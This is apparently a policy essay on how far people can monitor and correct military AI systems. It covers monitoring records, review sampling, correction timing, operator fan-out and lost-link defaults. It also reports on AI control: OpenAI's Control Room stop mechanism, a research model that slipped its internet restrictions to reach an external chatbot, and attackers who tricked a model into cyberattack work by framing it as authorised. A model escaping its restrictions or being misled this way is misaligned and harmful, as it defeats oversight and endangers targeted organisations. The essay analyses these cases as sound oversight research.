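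The parties to the weapons convention could have agreed on firmer rules at their seventh review conference, held in Geneva in November 2026. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports.

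A group of government experts has a two-year mandate to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, pointing out that 163 states had supported a call for negotiations at the UN General Assembly the month before.

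This is progress since the previous review conference, in December 2021, when the parties agreed only to spend ten days the following year considering proposals and possible measures. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) called that outcome wholly inadequate. The experts have since reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument, though not on its legal status, and have until 2028 to finish it. Even if they recommend a binding protocol and no party blocks it, it will bind only the states that choose to join it.

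## What has to be monitored, and is it?

Under NSPM-11, an AI system is controllable only if people can monitor its "operation and outcomes", but the memorandum does not list what they should watch. A commander who wanted to comply would need such a list, with a responsible person and a deadline for each item. A workable list might look like this, with operation in the first six rows and outcomes in the last four.

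| What to monitor | Who needs it | How soon | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Operator or analyst | Before the system acts on them | The data as the system received them, with source and date |
| Model version and settings | Operator, commander, and the service that maintains the model | Before each mission and after each update | Version, settings, and who changed them |
| Recommendations | The officer who approves them | Before approval | Every recommendation, including rejected ones |
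| Actions | Operator | While someone can still stop or reverse them | Time-stamped log of each step |
| Human approvals | Commander and legal adviser | Within a day | Who approved, what they could see, how long they took |
| Communications link | Operator | Within seconds | Gaps in contact and the last order the system received |
| What the system hit | Operator and commander | Before similar strikes continue | Point of impact, pictures from before and after |
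| What it missed | Commander and intelligence staff | Within days | A sample of the objects it passed over |
| Civilian harm | Every level up to the secretary | First report within hours | All reports received, the strike file, the findings |
| Error rates over time | Combatant commander, service, authorising official | Weekly and after each update | Number checked, errors found, how reviewers chose the sample |

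The deadlines are approximate, since a supply program allows more time than an interceptor. The records are for a later inquiry, so they have to survive the loss of the machine. A one-way attack drone destroys its log when it explodes, so it must send whatever the inquiry will need to a ground station first. Jamming can prevent that, in which case the record ends just when control of the drone became doubtful.

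The White House text of the memorandum defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analysing and recovering from degraded performance or data loss, including malfunctions and attacks. The public text never uses the term again. Under this definition, a system that worked as designed but hit the wrong building would probably not count as an incident.

### Watching the system work

Inputs are the first thing to monitor because a fault in them can pass unnoticed through a system that is working properly. On 28 February 2026, at the start of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that they killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound,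 and the main American targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard site.

Better information was available from commercial satellite pictures, which showed walls and entrances separating the school from the compound by about 2017 and a football field a year later. Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that an American analyst also recorded changes to the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the targeting database.

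Accounts differ on why nobody caught the mistake. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry said that some Central Command staff expected the Maven Smart System, Palantir's program for combining intelligence and planning strikes, to detect outdated or contradictory data. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. But three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform carried warnings to re-verify old intelligence and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Semafor's sources reached the conclusion stated in its title, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

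In the first account, staff relied on a check that the software did not perform; in the second, the software performed it and people overrode it, so the remedies are different. A log of which warnings appeared on whose screen, and who dismissed them, would help considerably in establishing which account is correct. Palantir has since built tools that re-review the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to a source cited in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Those tools will help only if someone has to act on the flags before the strike goes ahead.

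The model version matters because suppliers update their software often. If a service installs a new recognition model the day after a strike, an inquiry into that strike needs the old one. For language models even that may not be enough, since the same model can give different answers to the same question, so the inquiry also needs the answer the officer saw.

If a log records only that a major approved a target at 14:02, it proves little. It should also record what the major could see and for how long. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, an average of one every 86 seconds. Planners had prepared many of those targets beforehand and many people worked in parallel, so the average doesn't show that anyone rushed a particular approval. A record of how long each approval took would show whether anyone did, and a commander could also use it to notice that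 a tired shift had stopped reading.

Every step an AI agent takes needs to be recorded. Code.mil's *Fundamentals for Designing an AI-Augmented Tool Chain*, Pentagon guidance for software builders, recommends recording data at every point of interaction, including prompts, model outputs and agent actions, and keeping the ability to roll back both the model and what it produced. The same practice would suit an agent that orders fuel for a brigade. Its supervisor could not read thousands of log entries a day, so they would need alerts for the few steps that are expensive or hard to undo. Real-time scores of how much control humans have over the agent, or monitoring of the model's reasoning, might eventually help identify those steps.

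A failure in the communications link is easy to overlook because a drone that sends nothing may have lost contact or may have nothing to report. Engineers usually address this with a regular signal that shows only that the link is working, so the operator learns of a failure when the signal stops. The operator also needs confirmation that each order arrived, because a recall order the drone never received looks much the same on the operator's screen as one it received and is about to obey.

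### Why outcomes are harder to see

A machine can automatically produce most of the data on its own operation, but somebody has to collect the data on outcomes from the outside world, often from enemy-held territory. After an air strike, an aircraft or satellite must photograph the site, but smoke or cloud may obscure it and more urgent tasks may come first. StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2025), a commentary, describes how air and ground forces in the Second World War grew increasingly frustrated because they could not get timely and accurate information on what their bombing had achieved.

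AI can shorten part of this work. An interviewee told CBS News that algorithms assess damage "nearly instantly", and The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that American forces used AI for damage assessment in Iran, where they struck more than 3,000 targets within days. But the assessment still has to wait for a satellite to pass over and take a picture, and the picture may not show who was under a collapsed roof.

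Damage assessment can also miss an error if it checks only whether the weapon hit its aim point. At Minab both missiles struck the school building and its grounds, so an assessor who made only that check would have recorded a success. Finding the error required checking what the building was. An assessor or AI program that relied on the targeting database for this would have got the same wrong answer as the planners. Outcome monitoring therefore needs at least one source that the targeting process did not use.

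For civilian harm, those sources are often people, such as hospital staff, journalists, relatives and local officials. They can be quick. The Los Angeles Times reports that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible for Minab. By late September, almost seven months later, the Pentagon still had not released its full investigation, which officials said had been nearly complete for several months. Commanders may have learned from it privately, but Congress and the public could not check whether they had.

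The military also needs staff to gather and use such reports. Hegseth cut the Pentagon's civilian harm mitigation teams by 90%, according to Michigan Public (2026). Those teams helped commanders confirm that targets were military and draw up lists of places not to strike, including schools. Officials in the Minab inquiry said civilian-protection units never reviewed the site. The cut removed some of the people best placed to notice bad inputs or bad outcomes.

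Wrongly rejected targets are even harder to monitor. An analyst may see and correct a tractor marked as a rocket launcher, but if the program dismisses a launcher as a tractor, no mark appears on the screen, so nobody fires at it or assesses the damage. The mistake may come to light if the launcher later fires, but launchers that stay hidden or move away are never counted. A program can therefore look more accurate by flagging fewer things. The only remedy is to check some of the rejections, which takes a great deal of work when almost all of them are correct.

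### How many decisions must reviewers check?

If 1% of a program's recommendations are wrong and a reviewer checks *n* of them at random, the chance that all *n* are right is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That chance is 63% with 100 checks and reaches 95% with 299. If the error rate is 0.1%, the reviewer needs about 3,000 checks to reach 95%. Dividing three by the error rate gives the approximate number of checks needed for a 95% chance.

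This assumes that the reviewer recognises every error, and supervisors often do not. If they recognise only half, 0.5% of the recommendations are both wrong and recognisable, and the first figure doubles to about 600. The same arithmetic shows how hard it is to find missed targets. If a program rejects 100,000 vehicles and 50 of them are launchers, a reviewer with perfect judgement has to check nearly 6,000 rejections for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

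At twenty minutes a check, 299 checks take about 100 hours and 3,000 take about 1,000 hours. That is a large burden for the small teams that AI makes possible. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. If those 20 people also had to make 3,000 checks, each would spend about 50 hours on them, which would use up some of the labour the software saves.

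Reviewers also can't estimate the error rate precisely from a single error. One error in 299 checks is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 1.9%. Detecting a change in the rate takes even more checks. If an update doubled the rate from 1% to 2%, reviewers would need roughly 2,300 checks before the update and 2,300 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test. It is sensible to ask for a weekly error rate, but if the program is accurate, a small staff may need months to produce a useful estimate.

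All these figures assume that errors are independent, meaning that one wrong recommendation makes the next no more likely to be wrong. Software errors often aren't independent. An outdated map, for example, can make every recommendation in one district wrong without affecting the rest. Suppose errors come in runs of ten, and a reviewer checks 300 recommendations in the order the program made them. The reviewer has in effect checked only 30 separate cases, so at a 1% error rate the chance of finding any error falls to about 26%. Picking recommendations at random from the whole period and area largely solves this problem for past decisions, but it doesn't show how reliable the program will be next week, when a different map may be out of date.

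Reviewers can also make the same mistakes as each other, and random sampling does not correct for that. Semafor points out that human reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the Minab site was military. If every reviewer relies on the same outdated information, they have almost no chance of recognising that kind of error, and 3,000 checks are no better than 299. A few checks against recent imagery would be more useful.

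Sampling also measures how well a program works overall without protecting each person it endangers. If ten of 1,000 targets are wrong and reviewers check 299 before launch, they will catch about three on average, and the strikes on the other seven will go ahead. If a single error in some category of target could kill a hundred people, a commander needs a check on every target in that category, such as every building whose file is more than a year old, and can use sampling for the rest.

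### What the Pentagon monitors now

The best public evidence comes from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026), a review of ten AI projects, each from a different Pentagon organisation. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. The organisations included the Army, the Navy, Cyber Command and the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

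EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that officials on seven of the ten projects said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, while officials on the other three did not know whether anyone would. Officials on six projects said their offices had identified risks in operational use, and those on the other four said theirs had not. The six offices that found risks have at least looked for them, so their projects are not necessarily the most worrying. The other four may have safe projects or may not have examined them closely, and it is unclear from their answers which is true.

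A "don't know" answer doesn't mean that no one will monitor the system, because the project may be at an early stage or monitoring may be another office's job. But an official who doesn't know whether anyone will monitor a system cannot vouch that it is controllable.

GAO warned that the results do not apply to the department as a whole, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and probably had more. Even if GAO had picked the ten at random, three out of ten would be consistent with a true share between about 7% and 65%. The survey can therefore disprove a claim that officials on every project know how monitoring will work, but it cannot show how many do not. A random survey of ten has a 95% chance of catching a problem only if the problem affects at least 26% of projects, so a fault that none of the ten reported could still be common.

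GAO ran the survey from 12 June to 14 August 2025, almost a year before NSPM-11, so the answers don't show whether agencies follow the memorandum. For most of that period, the Pentagon's Responsible AI Working Council, where its organisations compare methods, was not meeting, having stopped in late 2024 and resumed in August 2025. Officials from four organisations told GAO that they had faced problems during the gap that collaboration could have eased, so the answers may reflect worse conditions than usual.

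Better coordination would not remove every obstacle. Bot Mutiny reports that the Marine Corps said tools for responsible AI were not available on classified systems, so secrecy can keep monitoring software off the systems that most need it. The Air Force said that suppliers' proprietary models were not transparent about their data, algorithms or characteristics. An operator can record everything such a model recommends and still be unable to find out why it went wrong.

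Staffing is another obstacle. The Responsible AI Division, whose tasks include testing and monitoring, had filled only three of its ten posts, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The services and agencies do most of the testing and monitoring, but the division is supposed to help them. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to address the shortage and give the council a charter, but KJZZ reported that it had done neither by 22 October. Hegseth had argued in January that the risk of moving too slowly on military AI outweighs the effects of "imperfect alignment".

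The department has since adopted a firmer rule for AI services that write the Pentagon's proprietary software. The rule is part of the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September. An approved service must let designated authorities audit and monitor its use. Developers must keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. If a drone's targeting code later proves faulty, investigators should be able to trace which model helped write it.

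The rule requires the service to permit an audit, but it does not require anyone to conduct one on a schedule. It also doesn't specify how long to keep the logs, and organisations can apply for exceptions. The instruction does not cover software in early research and prototyping until it moves into acquisition or use. If a unit took an experimental program to war, the rule would apply from then on, but the record of how developers built the program may already be incomplete.

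A broader clause in the same instruction could matter more. It requires organisations to set measurable performance benchmarks for "each AI-enabled capability", verify them before deployment and monitor them continuously during operation. Read literally, this applies to target-ranking programs that fall outside Directive 3000.09, and the three officials who answered "don't know" would now have to arrange monitoring. But the clause appears under the heading "AI in Software Development", so an office could argue that it covers only coding tools. The instruction also lets each organisation choose its own benchmarks, within Pentagon policy and industry standards. An office that set a benchmark for how often a model recognises a building in a photograph would still need a separate one for whether the building was a lawful target.

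## What corrective action is possible, and how quickly must it come?

Monitoring a system gives people control only if they can act on what they learn. NSPM-11 does not list the corrective actions it refers to, but a commander may have as many as eight. The table orders them roughly by how much of the mission each one gives up. Neither the memorandum nor Directive 3000.09 assigns them to levels of command, so the levels in the second column are suggestions based on who is likely to have the authority and the knowledge.

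| Corrective action | Who could hold it | What it costs the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Correct an instruction, such as the area to search | Operator, within the commander's orders | A few seconds of attention |
| Narrow permissions, so that a drone may track but not attack | Mission commander | Some targets escape, and people have more decisions to make |
| Pause | Operator | Time, fuel and perhaps surprise |
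| Abort the current attack or task | Operator | The target, and sometimes the munition |
| Recall | Mission commander | The rest of the mission for every machine recalled |
| Shut down | Mission commander, or the operator if harm is imminent | Every function, including those that still work, and possibly the machine |
| Restore an earlier version of the software | The service that maintains it, at the combatant commander's request | Hours or days out of use, and any later improvements |
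| Withdraw from service | Combatant commander for one region, the service or the secretary for the whole force | The capability, until a replacement is ready |

Restoring earlier software can take days, since the service has to load it onto every machine and check that critical safety features still work. The earlier version also has its own faults, including any security hole that the removed update had closed. Restoring software and withdrawing a system mainly protect later missions, so they are little help with a drone already in the air.

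Some machines don't allow all of the other steps either. A ground robot can pause by standing still, but a fixed-wing drone has to keep circling and burning fuel, and a missile cannot pause. Shutting down a drone in flight means crashing it, perhaps onto the people the operator wanted to protect. Pausing an AI agent that orders fuel does little harm, provided the agent responds to the command, but aborting its work halfway may leave half the trucks booked to the wrong depot. Commanders need to know before a mission which corrections each machine can carry out.

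Stopping a machine should usually require less authority than restarting it, because the operator sees the error first and a mistaken pause tends to do less harm than a mistaken strike. A ship's automatic defences are an exception, and the captain might reasonably keep the power to shut them down.

Restarting a paused system can also be dangerous. In the 2003 Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, and the Army responded by keeping launchers on standby so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before any launch. According to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a tactical director then ordered launchers back to ready status, meaning only to prepare them, and the system automatically engaged another friendly aircraft. The director either did not know the order would do this or forgot under pressure. Anyone lifting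 a pause should therefore be able to see what the system will do next.

OpenAI recently took several of these steps in its own research. After an incident in July 2026 involving another AI company, Hugging Face, it paused work in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access. It later allowed code to run through a narrower, more secure route, and assessed jobs individually before letting them resume. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. The stricter security caused significant costs and delays. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company has held back finished models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. An army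 in battle would find such delays much harder to accept.

### Fitting a correction into the time available

A correction has to take effect before the harm does. The intervention window runs from the first moment an error can be detected to the last moment its effect can be prevented, and four steps have to fit inside it:

detection + decision + transmission + system response ≤ intervention window

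Detection is the time until a person notices the error. Decision is the time that person takes to understand it and choose a correction. Transmission is the time the order takes to reach the machine, and system response is the time the machine takes to carry it out.

In an example with invented figures, a drone starts towards the wrong vehicle and can still break off up to 40 seconds after the error becomes visible. The operator notices after 10 seconds and takes 20 seconds to decide. The order takes 2 seconds to arrive and the drone takes 1 second to turn away. The total is 33 seconds, so the correction succeeds with 7 seconds to spare.

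Now suppose that three drones make the same kind of error at once and one operator deals with them in turn. All three alerts appear at 10 seconds. The operator decides about the first drone at 30 seconds, the second at 50 and the third at 70. Transmission and response take another 3 seconds, so the corrections take effect at 33, 53 and 73 seconds. The second and third are too late, even though the operator spent the same 20 seconds on each drone.

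A faster radio link would barely help, since it could save at most 2 seconds. The operator would have to decide about each drone in 9 seconds to correct all three in time. A better remedy is a single order that makes all three drones break off, because the operator would not have to judge each one separately first. If that decision also took 20 seconds, all three corrections would take effect at 33 seconds. The operator would lose some time but hit nothing by mistake, and could then work out which attacks to resume.

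In practice, nobody knows the length of the window that precisely. The vehicle may speed up, or a bus may pull in beside it. A plan that leaves only 7 seconds to spare relies heavily on an estimate made before the mission.

OpenAI's research computers provide a civilian comparison. In November 2026 the company announced Control Room, a central system for tracking and stopping the jobs that run on them. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* defines this exactly as the maximum time between Control Room receiving the instruction and the job being unable to make further progress. The figure therefore covers transmission and system response, which took 3 seconds in the drone example, but not detection or decision.

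Those two steps can take much longer. Under the rules that Help Net Security described in August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert pointed to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. A stop that used all of this time would take just over an hour, of which the 35 seconds would be about 1%.

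An incident in September took even longer to stop. A research model found a way to reach an external chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. The monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as expected. Staff were confused about whether it should have, which a faster switch would not have resolved. Someone shut the run down by hand about two and a half hours later, NDTV reports.

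The 35-second delay comes from a cache of recent permissions, which saves the software from requesting a new one each time a model produces output. OpenAI says it is trying to reduce the delay to zero. A weapon could have a similar delay if it checked its permissions only every few seconds, and designers would have to count that interval as part of its response time.

### How many systems can one person supervise?

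Robotics researchers estimate how many machines one person can run with a measure called fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start with the share of a person's time that one robot demands. A robot that can work alone for 10 minutes and then needs 20 seconds of help takes up 20 seconds in every 620, or about 3%. Fan-out is one divided by that share, which simplifies to:

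fan-out = (time a system can be left alone ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

The "plus one" is the robot that the person is helping while the others work alone. If the drones in the earlier example could fly alone for 10 minutes between 20-second interventions, fan-out would be 600 ÷ 20 + 1, or 31 drones for one operator. But that operator could not save two drones that needed help at the same moment.

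The formula assumes that the robots need help in perfect rotation and that the operator never rests. With only ten drones, interventions would take up about a third of the operator's time. The operator can start up to 7 seconds after an alert and still meet the 40-second window, so the response will be too late if the alert arrives during the first 13 seconds of an intervention on another drone. Each of the other nine drones is in that stage for 13 seconds in every 620, or about 2% of the time. The operator would therefore respond too late to roughly one alert in five, despite being free for two-thirds of the mission.

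Jamming or an outdated map could also set off alerts from all ten drones at once. If the operator handled them one at a time, the tenth correction would arrive after 213 seconds.

Olsen and Goodrich's example is a robot that crosses a field of trees and rocks and stops when it meets an obstacle, which wastes time but does no damage. They define how long a robot can be left alone as the time until its effectiveness falls below an acceptable level. For an armed drone, the limit should be the time until it could do serious harm, which may be much shorter. Olsen and Goodrich also warn that each intervention takes more effort as the number of robots grows, because the operator has to remember what every robot was doing.

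*Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates, from measurements of a single robot learning manual tasks, that one person looking after ten such robots would spend between 8.5% and 30.8% of their time helping them, depending on the task. The paper notes that these averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times", and suggests staggering the robots' work and pausing any robot that is waiting for help. A commander can stagger launches in the same way, but has much less control over when an enemy starts jamming.

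Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, distinguish between a robot that waits because the operator has not noticed it needs help and one that waits because the operator has noticed but is busy with another robot. A louder alarm helps only in the first case. In the second, the remedies are more operators, fewer robots or a correction that works on several robots at once. Crandall and Cummings also count the time an operator takes to choose which robot to help next, which the drone example leaves out.

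Researchers disagree about whether fan-out, an estimate of how many robots one person can manage, is too high or too low. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found that the two most common models overestimate the number. In practice, it depends on how long the supervisor thinks a robot can be left alone, and a supervisor who misjudges this will manage fewer robots than the formula predicts. By contrast, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* used mathematics and simulations of robots surveying an area, and found that the largest manageable team is always at least as large as fan-out. Variation in timing and the order in which the operator helps the robots both affect the limit.

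For weapons, the lower estimates are the safer guide. It makes sense to judge a team of survey robots by the total area it covers, because a robot that waits its turn still gets its share of the work done. But if a drone is heading for the wrong vehicle, good performance afterwards cannot make up for a late correction.

Another proposal, from *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018), is to let a robot that needs attention decide whether to join the queue for the operator or carry on without help. This keeps the operator from becoming a bottleneck, but it would also let an armed drone skip the human check just when the operator is busiest. It would be safer for the drone to join the queue and hold its fire until the operator is free.

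### What should happen when the link fails?

All these calculations depend on the order arriving. If jamming cuts the link, the machine follows a default that someone chose earlier. The main options are to stop, return or continue.

Stopping when a drone loses contact prevents further unsupervised action, but if every drone does this, an enemy can protect a whole column of tanks with a jammer. Returning saves the drone for another mission, but it requires navigation that works under jamming, and an enemy who knows the route can wait along it. Continuing allows the drone to carry on with its mission, but nobody can call it off.

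ARI considers lost communications the strongest military argument for autonomy, but also the situation with the highest risk of unintended attacks and escalation, because the human safeguard is missing. Together, these points make a single default for every weapon unwise.

A sensible default for a drone that loses contact with its operator depends on what could go wrong. An unarmed drone photographing a road can usually continue, since the worst likely result is the loss of the drone. A drone looking for new targets near a town should stop attacking and leave, because a missed target is generally less serious than an attack that nobody can correct. If a drone loses contact five seconds before hitting a target, continuing may be reasonable if an operator has just approved that target.

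Missile defence is the clearest case in which stopping is more dangerous than continuing when a system loses its link to its operators, since an attacker could jam the link and then fire at an undefended ship. The system should continue by default, but with tight limits on the direction, speed and type of object it may engage, because friendly aircraft may be nearby, as they were in Iraq in 2003.

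The default can also change the longer contact is lost. An attack drone might stop selecting new targets after ten seconds without contact, leave the area after two minutes and return home after ten minutes. Short interruptions would then have little effect, while a long one would steadily reduce what the drone could do. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a delayed link resembles a busy operator, since the robot has to manage alone in both cases, and that engineers already use set waypoints and built-in safeguards for robots with slow links.

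### Three proposals for enforcing a commander's authority

Burak Oktenli, who researches authority over autonomous systems, argues in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that American policy requires human judgment but provides no mechanism for it. If a machine finishes an action before anyone can review it, the commander is responsible for a decision they never made. Slowing every machine to human speed would give up too much, so Oktenli proposes building the commander's authority into the system in three ways.

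The first is to enforce permission outside the AI model. A separate mechanism, preferably tied to hardware that the model does not control, would check whether an action is authorised when the system tries to take it. Oktenli's evidence is a cyberattack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. State-linked attackers deceived a model by presenting the operation as an authorised defensive exercise, and the model then did most of the work in an attack on about thirty organisations. The same deception would not work on a separate check that does not rely on the model to determine what is authorised.

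OpenAI built Control Room on a similar principle. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each research job receives an identification number, which the software that runs the model checks before producing any output. Once someone stops the job, the software refuses further requests from it. OpenAI put the check there because the code for individual jobs changes too often to hold a critical safeguard reliably. This design also supports Oktenli's claim that a military unit could add such a check to a system whose inner workings it cannot inspect.

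A separate check can still allow the wrong attack if it receives false data. For example, if a drone may attack only inside a certain valley, a false satellite signal can make it appear to be there when it is elsewhere, and a check that works as designed would let it attack.

Oktenli also wants the system to wait a limited time for authorisation before any high-stakes action, and to abort if none arrives. This would solve much of the problem of the three drones, because the two that the operator could not reach in time would break off. A busy operator's mistakes would then lead to missed targets rather than civilian deaths. However, commanders who kept losing good targets would be tempted to approve attacks in batches, which would defeat the purpose.

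Control Room has this kind of default too, since it refuses all requests if the service becomes unavailable. OpenAI loses some research time when a request is refused, but the same default in a missile-defence battery could lead to deaths. Oktenli argues that an irreversible action should never be taken before it is authorised, but failing to intercept a missile is also irreversible. The proposal works for air defence only if a commander can authorise interceptions before the attack, for a limited area and period.

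The third proposal is to give the machine less authority when the stakes are higher. A drone could move or collect more sensor data by itself, but would need explicit human approval to attack near protected civilian buildings. It would also hand decisions back to a person when its data became less trustworthy. Depending on the case, the system would act, hand over to a human, hold or abort. This is more practical than a single rule for everything a drone does, and it saves the operator's attention for the decisions that need it.

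Someone still has to recognise the stakes. The targeting database listed the school at Minab as a military site, so a check that relied on it would have missed the school. Grading actions one at a time can also miss serious harm that builds up through a series of harmless-looking steps, a problem Oktenli describes well. Moving a drone, switching its sensor and passing on a location may each be low-stakes, but together they may leave a strike all but decided. The check would need to cover the whole sequence, and Oktenli does not explain how it would do so or report any trial of the design.

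### Would a five-second minimum help?

ARI proposes a simpler rule. Congress would require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Operational commanders could waive the requirement when a mission required it, if Congress was notified, and defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt.

ARI cites, among other evidence, a laboratory study of how long drivers need to understand the traffic around an automated car. According to ARI, people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and their understanding keeps improving noticeably until about seven. It calls five seconds a deliberately conservative minimum and accepts that operators also need training, good screens and commanders who expect them to question the machine.

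But an officer deciding whether a truck is carrying rockets or furniture has a quite different task from a driver looking at a road, and may need to consult a second image or call another unit. ARI's own account of the Patriot system also suggests that five seconds is too short. The operator in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds, and ARI concludes that at ten seconds or less the difference between automatic and manual operation becomes meaningless. If so, a weapon could comply with the five-second rule without giving anyone a meaningful chance to decide.

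The rule would also need to specify whether drones that request decisions at the same time share one five-second delay. If they do, an operator facing three requests has less than two seconds for each. Setting a minimum time per decision, with the other drones waiting their turn, would avoid this. Congress would also have to decide what happens if the operator doesn't respond. ARI wants human approval to be the norm, but it describes the delay as preserving "some possibility of intervention", which could mean that the weapon fires unless someone objects.

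A delay is a military disadvantage, though often a small one. Five seconds make no practical difference to a planned strike on a bridge. But a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers about 83 metres in that time, so a target might reach cover or drive into a crowd. The operator would need to see the current situation throughout the delay and be able to cancel the strike at the end of it.

The proposal's main value is that it puts the burden of proof on any service that wants to remove the human decision. The service would have to justify a waiver or show that an exemption applied. But five seconds is too short for many decisions, and people may not use even a longer period well.

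### Setting limits in advance

When there is too little time for a human decision, people can still decide beforehand what the machine may do. In NSPM-11's terms, this is closer to steering a system than to controlling it, but it can limit the damage done before people can correct the system.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes "advance control directives" for autonomous systems that will be out of contact, or that will act too fast or too slowly for people to follow. The idea comes from advance care directives, which patients sign to tell doctors how to treat them if they later become unable to decide. Devitt's less controversial examples include robots that search collapsed mines and torpedoes sent to disable a ship.

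A commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and specialists in simulation. They would slow down fast events, such as a response to a cyberattack, so that people could examine each decision. They would speed up slow ones, such as months of undersea surveillance. The commander would then sign a document with nine kinds of content:

- a description of the system and its weaknesses
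- the terrain, weather and other conditions in which it may operate
- the missions it may carry out
- the legal and policy rules that apply
- the commander's goals and tolerance for risk
- who is responsible for each function
- safety procedures
- plans for recovering a damaged machine
- the records it must keep for a later review

The signing commander would need detailed knowledge of the system. Senior leaders would need to understand its main decision points and limits. Devitt suggests that they should generally accept ultimate responsibility for deploying it. This arrangement fits a chain of command better than a technical setting that nobody above the operator has read. Australia, which Devitt uses as a case study, has not committed to the idea.

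The medical comparison is limited because a patient consents to treatment of his or her own body, whereas a commander's directive puts other people at risk without their consent. The machine must also recognise which situation in the directive it is facing. Even a careful directive may not help if the planners assumed an empty road and the road is full of refugees. Preparing directives also takes time, and a busy headquarters might sign the same template for every mission. An expiry time and a duty to stop when conditions fall outside the directive would reduce these risks, at least where stopping is safe.

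In *Synthesized Command & Control*, published in Breaking Defense, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University argue that approval of the final strike comes too late. By then the software may have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that leave the human only a few poor options. Approving every earlier step would sacrifice the speed that makes AI attractive. They therefore propose translating the commander's intent into constraints and weights that influence everything the system does.

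The model sorts behaviour by how often it changes. Lasting elements, such as a mission's purpose and the rules it must follow, are "low-frequency", while quick reactions to local conditions are "high-frequency". A weighting function, W(*f*), determines how strongly each kind affects what the system does. It might hold a drone closely to its plan in a stable situation and allow more improvisation in a fast-changing one.

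The criticism of last-minute approval is persuasive, but the model has problems. How quickly something changes is a poor guide to its importance. News that children have just entered a building is a sudden local change, but it should override everything else. Absolute prohibitions should be fixed constraints rather than weights, because a large enough military gain could outweigh even a heavily weighted rule against hitting a hospital. The article also uses the symbol S(*f*) in two ways, for the system's final behaviour in the text and for supervisory constraints in the figure. It reports no trial, so the model is still a research idea that a commander could not order a unit to use.

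Michael Santoro, a professor of management, makes a broader case for advance limits in another Modern War Institute article. He imagines soldiers who have been warned of a threat involving a white van and then see one. They may kill a family if they fire, or let a bomb through if they don't. Santoro argues that leaders should decide beforehand how to balance these errors, through doctrine and rules of engagement, and build that decision into the system. He thinks an operator under extreme pressure, with no more information than the machine has, is unlikely to make a better choice. He is equally sceptical that people would do better in unfamiliar situations, where a model might fail.

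This is a serious objection to relying on a last-second override or a five-second delay. But a person in an unfamiliar situation may sometimes need only to notice that something is strange and hold fire, without finding the right answer. By contrast, ARI warns that models can give confident wrong answers outside the conditions they were trained for.

Santoro would still have operators watch for signs that the whole system is failing, such as a pattern of attacks that drifts from what planners expected. They might catch an outdated map that way, but only after several errors had made the pattern visible. An operator may also have information the machine lacks. If a patrol radios that the white van is carrying a family, the operator needs to be able to abort that one attack immediately.

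## Do human supervisors catch the machine's mistakes?

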